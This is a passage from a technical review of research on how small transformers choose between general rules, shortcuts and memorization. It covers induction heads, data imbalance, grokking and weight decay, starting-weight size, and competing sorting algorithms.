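The main theorem links this ratio to the solution the network learns. There are two thresholds for $R$, both proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of possible trigger symbols. The trained network copies correctly for every pair of distances that fits within its maximum length if $R$ is below the lower threshold, and fails on some of those pairs if $R$ is above the upper one. The theorem doesn't determine the outcome between the thresholds or give their numerical values, so we can't use it to tell whether 0.14 is low enough. This version assumes unlimited data, but a second version gives the same result for a large enough sample.

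### Why longer and more varied distances weaken the shortcut

An untrained network spreads its attention evenly, so each token in a sequence of length $T$ receives $1/T$ of it. The training signal is proportional to this share, so short sequences influence training more than long ones.

Each training sequence strengthens both the induction head and a positional link from the sequence's last position to its middle position. The induction head helps with sequences of every length, while the link helps only with sequences of the same length. After training on a mixture of distances, the positional link for distance $\ell$ has a strength of roughly $q_\ell/\ell$, and the induction head has the sum of these contributions. $R$ is therefore the strength of the strongest positional link relative to that of the induction head. Only the strongest link matters, because one link that overrides the induction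 head is enough to make the network fail on test sequences of that length.

Short distances are harmful because a single one can supply much of the total signal. With distances from 1 to 10, distance 1 alone supplies 34 percent of it. Reducing $R$ to 0.1 takes 12,367 equally common distances if they start at 1, but only 17 if they start at 10.

More trigger symbols, by contrast, favor the positional shortcut over the induction head. A positional link works for any trigger, but the network in this analysis has to learn separately to match each symbol with its earlier copy. With $n$ triggers, each match gets only $1/n$ of the signal.

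The most efficient training mix isn't uniform either. Longer sequences take more compute to process, and Kawata and colleagues looked for the mix that needs the least compute while keeping $R$ no higher than $1/n$. It contains only the distances 1 to $n$, each in proportion to its length. For four triggers, the shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, which give an $R$ of 0.25. Equal shares of the same distances would give 0.48.

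### What one step of training leaves open

The theorem covers only two training steps, starting with all weights at zero. The first is a large step on the weights that determine the network's output, and the second is on its attention weights. The network has a single layer and receives each token together with the previous one. An ordinary transformer would need an extra layer to identify the previous token. The proof doesn't cover later training, although little in the training data would lead a network to drop a shortcut that is right on every training sequence.

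In experiments with this simplified network, accuracy on sequences with unequal stretches generally rose as the range of distances widened. The network needed a wider range when there were more triggers. Its errors also fitted the theory. It often copied either the middle token or the token in the correct position for the shortest training distance, and both errors became rarer as the range widened.

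Kawata and colleagues then trained an ordinary three-layer transformer with AdamW, a standard training method, and without the built-in information about previous tokens. More variety again improved accuracy and reduced the positional errors, but more gradually. They stopped each run once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90 percent, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have changed the result. In both sets of experiments, the networks learned to handle triggers in unfamiliar places, but neither set tested length generalization, because the test sequences were no longer than the training ones.

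### When a misleading pattern helps

Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that completely removing a shortcut's advantage can make things worse, even if variety works by weakening the shortcut.

Chou and Hoang trained networks to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. A simpler method is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. They call this the shortcut, but by the definitions used here it is a heuristic, because it is wrong on some training problems. It gives the right answer for 3, 17, 6, 2, 7, where the sum is 35 and the largest number, 17, is also odd. It gives the wrong answer for 3, 18, 6, 2, 6, where the sum is again 35 but the largest number, 18, is even.

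The experimenters chose training problems so that the heuristic was right on 50, 70 or 90 percent of them. At 50 percent, it is no better than guessing. Every 100 epochs (passes through the training data), they tested each network on 2,048 problems for which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. A run counted as generalizing if the network got all of these right in any test. The table shows the share of 30 seeds that generalized.

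| Network | Heuristic right on 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The two-layer networks learned the true rule more often when the training set was more misleading, while the one-layer, one-head network learned it less often. When the heuristic was right on 90 percent of the training problems, the one-layer network kept using it for all 15,000 epochs.

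The training set had 16,384 of the 3.2 million possible problems, so a network that passes the test has not just memorized answers. But every problem has five numbers, so the result doesn't show that the network could add six.

The table also counts runs that passed once and later got worse. Chou and Hoang found such regressions when they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, which shrinks a network's weights faster during training. With two layers, two heads and 90 percent agreement, 21 of the 30 runs reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of these then fell back to nearly the heuristic's performance and six stayed general. Some runs with the lower setting also regressed, so 77 percent is an upper limit on the share that ended training with the true rule.

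Imbalance also helped with other heuristics. When the heuristic used the first number instead of the largest, the two-layer, two-head network generalized in 0, 67 and 77 percent of runs. Chou and Hoang also tried a task where the answer is the remainder of the sum after division by 3, so the first number's remainder matches the answer a third of the time by chance. No two-layer network generalized at that rate. When the heuristic was right on 50 percent of problems, 90 percent of the two-layer, two-head runs generalized, and when it was right on only 15 percent, 93 percent did. It seems to help if the first number carries some information about the answer, even if its remainder matches the answer less often than chance.

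The effect of depth was less consistent. When the heuristic was the largest number's remainder after division by 3, a one-layer network did best. It generalized in half of its runs, compared with 27 percent for the best two-layer network. Balanced data didn't always cause failure. When Chou and Hoang used numbers from 0 to 10 in the original task, the two-layer, two-head network generalized in all ten runs on balanced data.

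### The proposed gradient mechanism

Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong heuristic helps because the network finishes learning it quickly. Once the network is confident on the 90 percent of problems where the heuristic is right, those problems produce little further training signal. The remaining 10 percent still produce a strong signal, which pushes the network toward the true rule. A second layer lets the network learn that rule while the first layer keeps the heuristic. With balanced data, the heuristic never becomes reliable, so neither group of problems produces a stronger signal.

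To test this, the researchers compared the gradients from equal numbers of problems of each kind at the end of training. With 90 percent agreement, the problems that contradict the heuristic produced a gradient 8.8 times larger in the one-layer, one-head network and 16.8 times larger in the two-layer, two-head network.

We would expect a ratio of about nine from any network that relies only on the heuristic. To minimize its loss, such a network should give the heuristic's answer a probability of 0.9. Each problem pushes that answer's score up or down by an amount equal to the probability given to the wrong answer, which is 0.1 when the heuristic is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. But the heuristic is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so the total pushes cancel. A ninefold signal per problem is therefore not enough by itself to displace the heuristic, and it did not do so in the one-layer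 networks.

The higher ratio in two-layer networks could be a cause of generalization or a result of it, since learning the true rule also changes a network's gradients. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They compared networks that did and didn't generalize, but they didn't alter the gradients to see whether the outcome changed. Other measurements have the same limitation. In the two-layer, two-head network, runs that generalized ended with 22 percent of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62 percent in runs that didn't. This confirms that the successful networks had moved away from the heuristic, but it doesn't explain why.

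The results also fit a different explanation, in which learning the heuristic gives the network part of the true rule. To use the largest number, the network must learn which numbers are odd, and it needs the same information to work out whether the sum is odd. With balanced data, no single number predicts the answer well, so the network has no simple rule to learn first. Chou and Hoang measured how well the attention heads' output distinguished odd numbers from even ones, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. With 90 percent agreement, the two-layer, two-head network scored 0.80 when its use of the heuristic peaked. The same kind of network trained on balanced data scored 0.29. Training a network to recognize odd numbers before training it on balanced data would help to separate the two explanations.

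*The Power of Power Law* (2026) reports that imbalance can help even without a misleading pattern. It treats a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1 - 4 as a chain of three skills: multiplying by 3, adding 1 and subtracting 4. Models learned both multi-step arithmetic and state tracking better when a few skills were very common in training and most were rare than when all were equally common, even though the tests used all skills equally often. The paper also proves that the uneven distribution requires much less training data for a simplified task that combines skills.

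### Inferring a hidden case from visible ones

Chou and Hoang's training data included correct answers for every kind of problem, even when some kinds were rare. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a network can learn part of a rule when the training data includes no answers for that part.

The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and change step by step. In the main version, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbors contain an odd number of ones. This rule, Rule 150, is a table with eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by giving the network no feedback wherever its pattern occurred.

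The network still receives indirect information about the missing entry. It predicts four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. If it gets the hidden pattern wrong, the error spreads to neighboring cells one step later, and the network gets feedback on some of them.

Guessing from similar patterns doesn't work here. If the hidden pattern is 010, the right output is 1, but the three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 000 and 011) all give 0. Gray proves that several standard methods based on similarity can't get the hidden entry right.

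Gray also used two rules, D and G, in which the next value depends on five cells, so each has 32 patterns. The table shows how often two-layer transformers predicted the hidden patterns correctly. A run counts as successful if it got at least 70 percent of them right.

| Rule and training | Patterns hidden | Accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 150, 50 epochs | 1 of 8 | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
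| Rule 150, 220 epochs, six patterns that had failed before | 1 of 8 | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, predicting only one step | 8 of 32 | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Rule D, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 8 of 32 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 14 of 32 | 99.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 16 of 32 | 55.3% | 0 of 10 |
| Rule G | 24 of 32 | 97.1% | 10 of 10 |

When the network predicts only one step, the data don't determine the hidden outputs, because any output fits the feedback equally well, just as quus and plus fit the same small sums. The accuracy of 63.1 percent is about what the network would get by always giving the more common answer.

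With two or more steps, the visible cells can determine the hidden ones. Gray checked this for Rule 150 with an equation solver, and two steps were enough in every case. There were about 31 equations for every 12 or 13 unknown cells. The 13 failures in the longer runs were therefore not due to missing information. However, the solver assumes that every cell is exactly 0 or 1, whereas the network passes probabilities from one step to the next. This may allow other solutions, and Gray reports that some runs settled on a different rule.

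Rounding the predictions leaves the same information in the data but makes the rule harder to learn, because a small change in a prediction then usually has no effect on the next step. Accuracy under Rule D fell from 96.7 to 65.5 percent. Training can therefore fail to find a rule even when the data determine it.

The number of visible patterns also mattered. Under Rule D, the network inferred 14 hidden patterns almost perfectly but failed completely with 16. Under Rule G, it could handle 24. Gray attributes the difference to how tightly each rule links its patterns. The solver was used only for Rule 150, though, so it isn't clear whether the visible data no longer determined Rule D when 16 patterns were hidden, or the network could no longer learn the rule from that data.

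A second experiment used chains of two operations, such as XOR followed by OR, on numbers from 0 to 63. Seven operations gave 49 possible pairs, and Gray left one pair out of training at a time. The network had to infer both operations from an example, then apply them to a new number. Across all 49 pairs, accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8 percent and ranged from 9.2 to 73.2 percent.

The network scored 28.2 percent on one of the harder pairs, a right shift, which drops a number's last binary digit, followed by XOR. Gray suggests that the visible pairs constrain this combination too weakly because the right shift discards information. But a simple program that built a table for each operation from the same training data and then tried every pair got 99.8 percent. The data was therefore sufficient for a method that already treated the operations as separate, reusable parts, which the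 transformer only partly learned to do.

These results are relevant to problems whose answers people can't check. If a wrong answer to a hard problem leads to errors that people can detect, training can correct the model without anyone knowing the right answer. But in the first experiment, this worked only after the network became good at the visible cases. Under Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed close to zero until accuracy on the visible cells passed about 85 percent.

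### How many sources a network can memorize

Each of Gray's networks learned a single rule or set of operations. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) varied the number of rules used to generate the training data.

They used Markov chains to generate sequences hundreds of symbols long from an alphabet of ten symbols. A Markov chain gives the probability of each possible next symbol, given the current one. Training always drew new sequences from a fixed set of $K$ chains, so $K$ measures the variety of sources, not the number of examples.

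A network can predict the next symbol in two ways. It can work out which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use a stored copy of that chain's transition table, or it can find earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence and count what followed them. The second method is a statistical version of the induction head, and it also works for chains that were not in training. For chains that were in training, the first method is better, because recognizing a chain takes fewer symbols than estimating its transition probabilities from scratch.

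Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in two-layer transformers.

| Number of chains | What the network does |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 94 | Memorizes the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalizes at first, then memorizes with more training |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalizes and appears to stay that way |

The first threshold depends on which solution forms faster. An induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. Near 94 chains, the result depended on the random seed. Some networks formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

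The evidence for this mechanism is causal. The first threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in part of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing. Causal evidence for Chou and Hoang's proposal would require similar interventions.

The second threshold seems to depend on how much the network can store. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold. The estimate of 7,000 for this threshold is less certain than the estimate for the first. The researchers got it by extrapolating from how long networks took to start memorizing, and a second method, based on the share of chains memorized, gave about 5,000.

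In the middle range, a network tested partway through training would generalize well, but it later stops doing so. Some of Chou and Hoang's networks also lost the general rule, but they returned to a heuristic that was wrong on some training problems. Networks in the middle range instead move to a method that predicts the training chains better.

### What each study means by variety

The word "variety" refers to different things in these experiments, and more of it doesn't always help.

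| What varies | Effect of having more | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between triggers (Kawata and colleagues) | Favors the induction head | The shortcut needs a separate link for each distance |
| Trigger symbols (Kawata and colleagues) | Favors the shortcut | The induction head needs a separate match for each symbol |
| Markov chains (Gibson and colleagues) | Favors the induction head | The network has to memorize each chain separately |
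| Visible entries of a rule (Gray) | Helps the network infer the hidden entries | Each entry adds constraints |
| Problems that contradict a heuristic, up to half of the total (Chou and Hoang) | Helped the smallest network but hurt two-layer ones | Uncertain |

The findings of Kawata et al. and Gibson et al. agree closely. In both, every training example improves the general solution, while the narrow solution has to learn each distance or chain from only a fraction of the examples. Variety favors the general solution if it divides the narrow solution's training signal more than the general solution's. Trigger symbols favor the narrow solution because they divide the general solution's signal more.

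Chou and Hoang's result doesn't contradict this. Balancing the data makes the heuristic useless but doesn't make the true rule easier to learn. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' training graphs below capacity didn't reward the shortcut, but they didn't teach the network its full range either.

Extra capacity also has different effects in different settings. A second layer helped Chou and Hoang's networks learn the true rule in most tasks. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, a network with more capacity could memorize more chains, so it would need more varied training data to remain general.

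Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) found in *The emergence of sparse attention* that repetition in the data and shorter sequences both make focused attention patterns, including induction heads, form faster. Kawata and colleagues' formula is consistent with both this finding and the advantage of long distances in the copying task. Moving from distances of 1 to 10 to distances of 10 to 19 cuts the induction head's signal to about a quarter, so it should form more slowly. But the strongest positional link falls to a tenth, so the induction head still becomes stronger relative to the positional shortcut.

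Some researchers now study different kinds of variety separately. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) focuses on the variety of linguistic types instead of combining all kinds of diversity in one measure. It cites earlier work on an artificial command language, where adding more verbs to the training data let models use a held-out verb, "jump", in new combinations. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varies four properties one at a time: the number of examples, the size of the vocabulary, the number of rules, and the share of tokens that always play the same role in training. The test reverses those roles, so a model that has tied a token to its usual role gets the answer wrong.

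## How weight decay, starting weights and chance select a solution

Two networks can learn different solutions from the same training data. The solution also depends on how strongly training penalizes large weights, how large the starting weights are, and the random seed.

### The late jump from memorizing to generalizing

A network can answer all its training problems correctly long before it learns the rule behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer transformers to fill in tables of operations. One was division modulo 97, in which 3 ÷ 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100 leaves a remainder of 3. The network trained on half of the table and had to work out the rest. It got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps, but improved little on the other entries until about step 100,000. By about a million steps, it was close to perfect on those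 too. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

Networks take longer to generalize when they train on less data. When a network saw 25 to 30 percent of the table for combining shuffles of five objects, removing 1 percent of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Some tables never led to grokking, such as the one for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, which the networks only memorized even when they trained on 95 percent of the entries.

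The test problems, like those in the modular addition that Nanda and colleagues studied, are new pairs of familiar symbols and are no larger than the training problems. Grokking therefore shows that a network can replace a lookup table with a rule that covers the whole table, such as adding angles, but it isn't evidence of length generalization.

### Which solution needs smaller weights

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. If $P$ is the size of all the weights together (the square root of the sum of their squares), training minimizes

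$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2.$$

The first term measures how poorly the network predicts the training answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Power and colleagues tried many changes to training, and weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still reduce the first term by raising the logits of those answers, which makes it more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which increases the penalty. If two circuits both give the right training answers, the network does best by relying mainly on the one that produces larger logits for the same weight size, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

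Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to form. The network memorizes first, and weight decay gradually shifts its weights to the general circuit. In a simple simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one memorizing and one general, the delay before generalization disappeared when both tables could be learned equally fast. When the general table was less efficient, the simulated network never generalized.

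Efficiency depends on the amount of data because a memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already covers it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each memorized example adds 1 to $P^2$, and that a general circuit with the same logits always needs a $P^2$ of 1,600. Memorizing has the smaller penalty with 1,000 examples, but almost twice the general circuit's penalty with 3,000. The penalties are equal at the critical dataset size of 1,600 examples. Changing $\alpha$ multiplies both penalties by the same amount, so it doesn't change the critical dataset size.

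### Testing the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113. They first measured the efficiency of each kind of circuit separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. To get networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit, they used large training sets and checked that over 95 percent of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method. With more data, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between seeds, and some memorizing circuits were more efficient than some general ones.

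The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general solution, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table until the networks got every problem right, then continued training on only part of it. If that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed problems fell to nearly zero. As predicted, the change was sharp and happened at the same size for every strength of weight decay.

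Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because the network went back to memorizing even though it already answered every problem in the smaller training set correctly. Some of Chou and Hoang's networks also lost the true rule under stronger weight decay, but their training data stayed the same. For developers, ungrokking means that further training on a small set of correct, easy examples can destroy a general solution the network already has.

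Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly improved late in training but ended with middling accuracy, including one at 83 percent. This is weaker support for the theory, which is also compatible with every network settling on one circuit or the other.

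Stronger weight decay can still make grokking happen sooner. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time to generalize is proportional to the strength of weight decay raised to the power −0.64. Doubling the strength would cut the time by about 36 percent.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues did not use it. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suggest that training without weight decay also favors efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking is slow without it.

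Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is essential for generalization. They trained a network on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network modulo 107. The second network generalized from 20 percent of the table without weight decay, even as its weights grew. Without the first network's help, it did not generalize within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

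This shows that a network can reach the general solution by another route, but it is a weak objection to the efficiency account. The second network received more information than the correct answers alone. Twenty percent of the table for modulus 107 is about 2,290 examples, which is probably above the critical size as Varma and colleagues define it. Some of their networks with fewer examples generalized fully after millions of passes through the data, so the networks trained without help may only have needed more time.

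The training method can also change how many neurons carry out a solution without changing the solution. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31. Measured by the size of their outgoing weights, the 256 neurons in the first layer were equivalent to about 154 equally used ones. Rescaling the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron raised this number to 254. Both kinds of network added angles, with similar test accuracies of 99.8 and 97.6 percent.

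The networks that used more neurons performed better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. When Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from Llama3-8B, its accuracy fell only partly, as one would expect of a heuristic bundle. Sager and colleagues' results show that a network with a single orderly method can also lose neurons without failing completely.

### Large and small starting weights

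A network's starting weights are random, but the developer chooses their typical size. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) connects this choice to grokking. Networks can fit the training data across a wide range of overall weight sizes, but they perform well on test data only within a narrower range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore memorize the training data quickly but generalize only after weight decay has shrunk its weights into that range. The researchers used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

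Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* that the size of the starting weights can also change which solution the network ends up with. In their task, four symbols stand for operations: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. Each problem contains a number followed by two of these symbols, along with some irrelevant numbers.

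The researchers trained on correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols and left out the pair 4, 3. For the pair 3, 4, they deliberately used a wrong answer, subtracting 6 instead of 10. A network that applies the two symbols separately should subtract 10 for the missing pair, while one that treats each pair as a unit and ignores the order should subtract 6.

Networks with small starting weights tended to subtract 10, and those with larger ones tended to subtract 6. With very large starting weights, deep networks did poorly even on pairs from training. In a two-layer network that subtracted 10, the first attention layer combined the number with each symbol separately. In one that subtracted 6, the first attention layer combined the two symbols first, so the next layer received almost the same input for (3, 4) and (4, 3).

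Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network that starts with small weights has to increase them during training, so it tends to learn the solution that requires the least increase. Applying symbols separately requires four operations, whereas treating pairs as units requires ten. This resembles the efficiency account of grokking, although here the preference comes from the starting weights as well as from weight decay.

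The researchers call subtracting 10 reasoning and subtracting 6 memorizing, but the training data don't clearly favor the first. The order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the result, so ignoring the order works for every training pair. Applying the symbols separately fails for 3, 4. The experiment therefore shows that starting weights influence which of two patterns a network extends to a new case, but it doesn't show that small weights make the network find the correct one. The reported accuracies are also the best from nine learning rates, so they show what networks can achieve more than what they usually achieve.

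Small starting weights combined with strong weight decay also helped on two language benchmarks that test new combinations of familiar parts. On one, COGS, networks trained with and without this combination all got over 99 percent of familiar kinds of sentences right, but their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds differed considerably. Zhang and colleagues changed starting weights and weight decay together, so these results don't separate their effects.

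Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, used a similar task with only one correct rule. Each operation is a random rearrangement of 16 symbols, and a network must apply two operations in order. It trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and is then tested on the other 19. The table shows the average accuracy on the new pairs when weight decay was active at different times. Weight decay limited to a 5,000-step window was four times as strong as constant weight decay, so the total amount was the same.

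| When weight decay was active | Accuracy on new pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 15% |
| All 20,000 steps | 91% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 400 to 5,400 | 93% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |

Ali concludes that weight decay at the start has no effect, but strong weight decay at the very start seems more likely to do lasting harm. The windows starting at steps 0 and 400 share 4,600 steps, so they should give similar results if weight decay did nothing in the first 400 steps, and they don't.

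Ali also found that smaller starting weights are not always better. All 12 seeds reached at least 84 percent accuracy with fairly large starting weights, but only 8 of 12 exceeded 50 percent with weights less than half that size. According to Ali's analysis, the general solution forms more slowly from smaller weights, so training can end before it has formed. The timing effect did not appear in modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay led to grokking five times faster than weight decay applied only during a limited window.

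### Two ways to sort a list

In these experiments, the general solution competes with some form of memorizing. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between two orderly methods that both work almost perfectly on the training task.

The network receives 16 different whole numbers in random order and writes them from smallest to largest. At each step, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. A single attention layer can do this, but the researchers used two layers, each with one attention head, and gave the network no information about positions. They kept the order of the training data the same and changed only the random starting weights.

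The trained networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly. When Gatmiry and colleagues ablated the second attention layer, some networks, which they call single-stage, still sorted every list. In the others, which they call two-stage, accuracy on whole lists dropped to nearly zero. No network could sort without its first attention layer.

The two-stage networks remained almost perfect on longer lists, even when the list contained every number in the vocabulary, but the single-stage networks did not. By this report's definitions, the single-stage solution is a shortcut but not a heuristic bundle, because it uses the same kind of search at every step.

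### Why crowded lists cause errors

Longer lists drawn from the same range of numbers have smaller gaps, on average, between neighbors in sorted order. If a list has $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$, and the share of gaps equal to 1 is $K/N$. The table shows both for $N = 256$.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
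| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the single-stage networks' failure to the rarity of small gaps in training. A list of 16 numbers has about one gap of 1 on average, but long runs of consecutive numbers are much rarer. The chance that 16 random numbers from 1 to 256 are all consecutive is about 2 in $10^{23}$, and training used only about 246 million lists.

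The single-stage networks failed on lists of consecutive numbers even when these were no longer than the training lists. As with long chains of carries in addition, a kind of problem that is very rare at the training size becomes common at larger sizes.

Training on longer lists made the single-stage networks more reliable on runs of consecutive numbers. When the whole list was consecutive, networks trained on lists of 32 output 89 percent of the numbers correctly, although a single mistake makes the whole list wrong. Networks trained on lists of 64 made no mistakes on these lists.

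The attention patterns suggest why crowding matters. At the training length, the attention head in a single-stage network gives substantial attention to about 3.6 numbers, usually the correct next one and some slightly larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues think the MLPs then choose among them. When the list is eight times longer, the head gives substantial attention to 8.7 numbers, so the choice is harder. In two-stage networks, the first layer attends to only 3.1 numbers at that length.

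### How the second layer narrows the search

When the next number is only 1 larger, the first layer of a two-stage network can usually find it alone, and most of these networks stay fully accurate on such steps without the second attention layer. The second layer becomes essential when the gap is larger.

The researchers confirmed this by forcing each layer to attend to a different number. When they redirected the second layer, the network nearly always wrote the number they had chosen. Redirecting only the first layer's direct contribution to the answer had almost no effect once the gap reached 20.

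At medium gaps, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for its search. Suppose the network has just written 250 and the next number is 262. If the first layer attends to 270, the second only has to compare numbers between 250 and 270, so it doesn't need an accurate ranking of the whole vocabulary.

To test this idea, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to various numbers after the network had written 250. The second layer usually attended most to a number between 250 and the first layer's target. That number rose with the target but leveled off at about 300. In normal use, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the first layer.

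The pattern did not hold when the first layer's target was very close to 250, as it would be on a crowded list. The narrowed search is therefore a good explanation for success on lists somewhat longer than those in training, but success on the most crowded lists must depend more on how well the first layer handles small gaps.

Two-stage networks failed abruptly when a gap was too large, although they could typically handle larger gaps than single-stage networks. The largest gap they could handle was smaller when the training lists were longer, because long lists rarely contain large gaps. Essentially all of the two-stage networks trained on lists of 16 or more numbers were perfect on the longest lists, but none of those trained on shorter lists were.

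### Steering the choice

Gatmiry and colleagues could control which solution emerged by making one layer's starting weights slightly larger than the other's. The next table shows the results for 100 seeds in each condition, with numbers from 1 to 128.

| Starting size, layer 1 | Starting size, layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

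The researchers suggest that larger starting weights in a layer produce larger gradients, which makes that layer develop first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, the second has little left to learn. The networks' performance on longer lists generally changed with the solution, though some networks with a larger second layer generalized less well than ordinary two-stage networks.

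Increasing both layers' starting weights together had a less regular effect. With very small weights, about half the networks became two-stage, and with very large ones almost none did. In between, the more common solution varied with the size of the weights.

Task difficulty also affects which solution a network learns. With numbers up to 64, nearly all the networks were single-stage, but with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage. A larger vocabulary of numbers may make neighboring numbers harder for a single layer to tell apart. Wider networks, which can represent each number more distinctly, were more often single-stage. With a vocabulary of 256, every network with an embedding width of 32 was two-stage, and none with a width of 80 was.

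Adding a second attention head to each layer removed the problem in a different way. In one set of experiments, all the two-layer networks with two heads per layer were single-stage, and all generalized to longer lists. Networks with one layer and two heads also generalized. The weakness is therefore limited to solutions that use only one layer and a single head.

### When the simpler solution generalizes better

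If simplicity means using fewer layers, the sorting result is a counterexample to many researchers' expectation that simpler solutions generalize better. But using more layers doesn't always improve generalization. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

In this task, the two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The single-stage networks handled these cases better but had more trouble with repeated numbers. Suppose a head gives the minimum an attention score of $a_1$ and gives each of $n$ copies of the next number a score of $a_2$. The minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

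$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln n.$$

With 100 copies, the difference must be at least 4.6. The researchers suggest that a second layer helps with such fine distinctions, but they traced the mechanism in less detail than they did for sorting.

A third task was making change by repeatedly choosing the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer again tended to generalize better, but the correlation was weaker than in sorting.

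In sorting, a developer could identify the better networks by ablating the second layer and testing on short lists, without using any long ones. But the same test would select the worse networks in minimum-finding. An internal test like this is useful only if someone already knows which mechanism works on harder problems, either from harder examples or from understanding where each mechanism fails.

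### What a different seed can change

Gatmiry and colleagues usually trained on a single length. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similarly divided results in transformers trained on a range of lengths. For each network size, they trained 200 seeds on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on problems with 40. They also trained 250 seeds on counting problems of length up to 30 and tested them at length 60.

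At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did poorly. The groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of the share of exact answers, so strict scoring alone didn't create them. When networks split this way, their average accuracy can be 50 percent even if few of them score close to 50 percent.

One-layer networks had perfect accuracy at the training lengths but failed on the longer problems, however wide they were. With eight heads per layer, successful networks first appeared at three layers, and the share of successful seeds then rose gradually with size. But if a researcher trains only one network at each size, moving from an unlucky seed to a lucky one can look like a sudden new ability. In counting, making networks wider sometimes lowered the average accuracy because fewer seeds succeeded, although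 the successful networks did not get worse.

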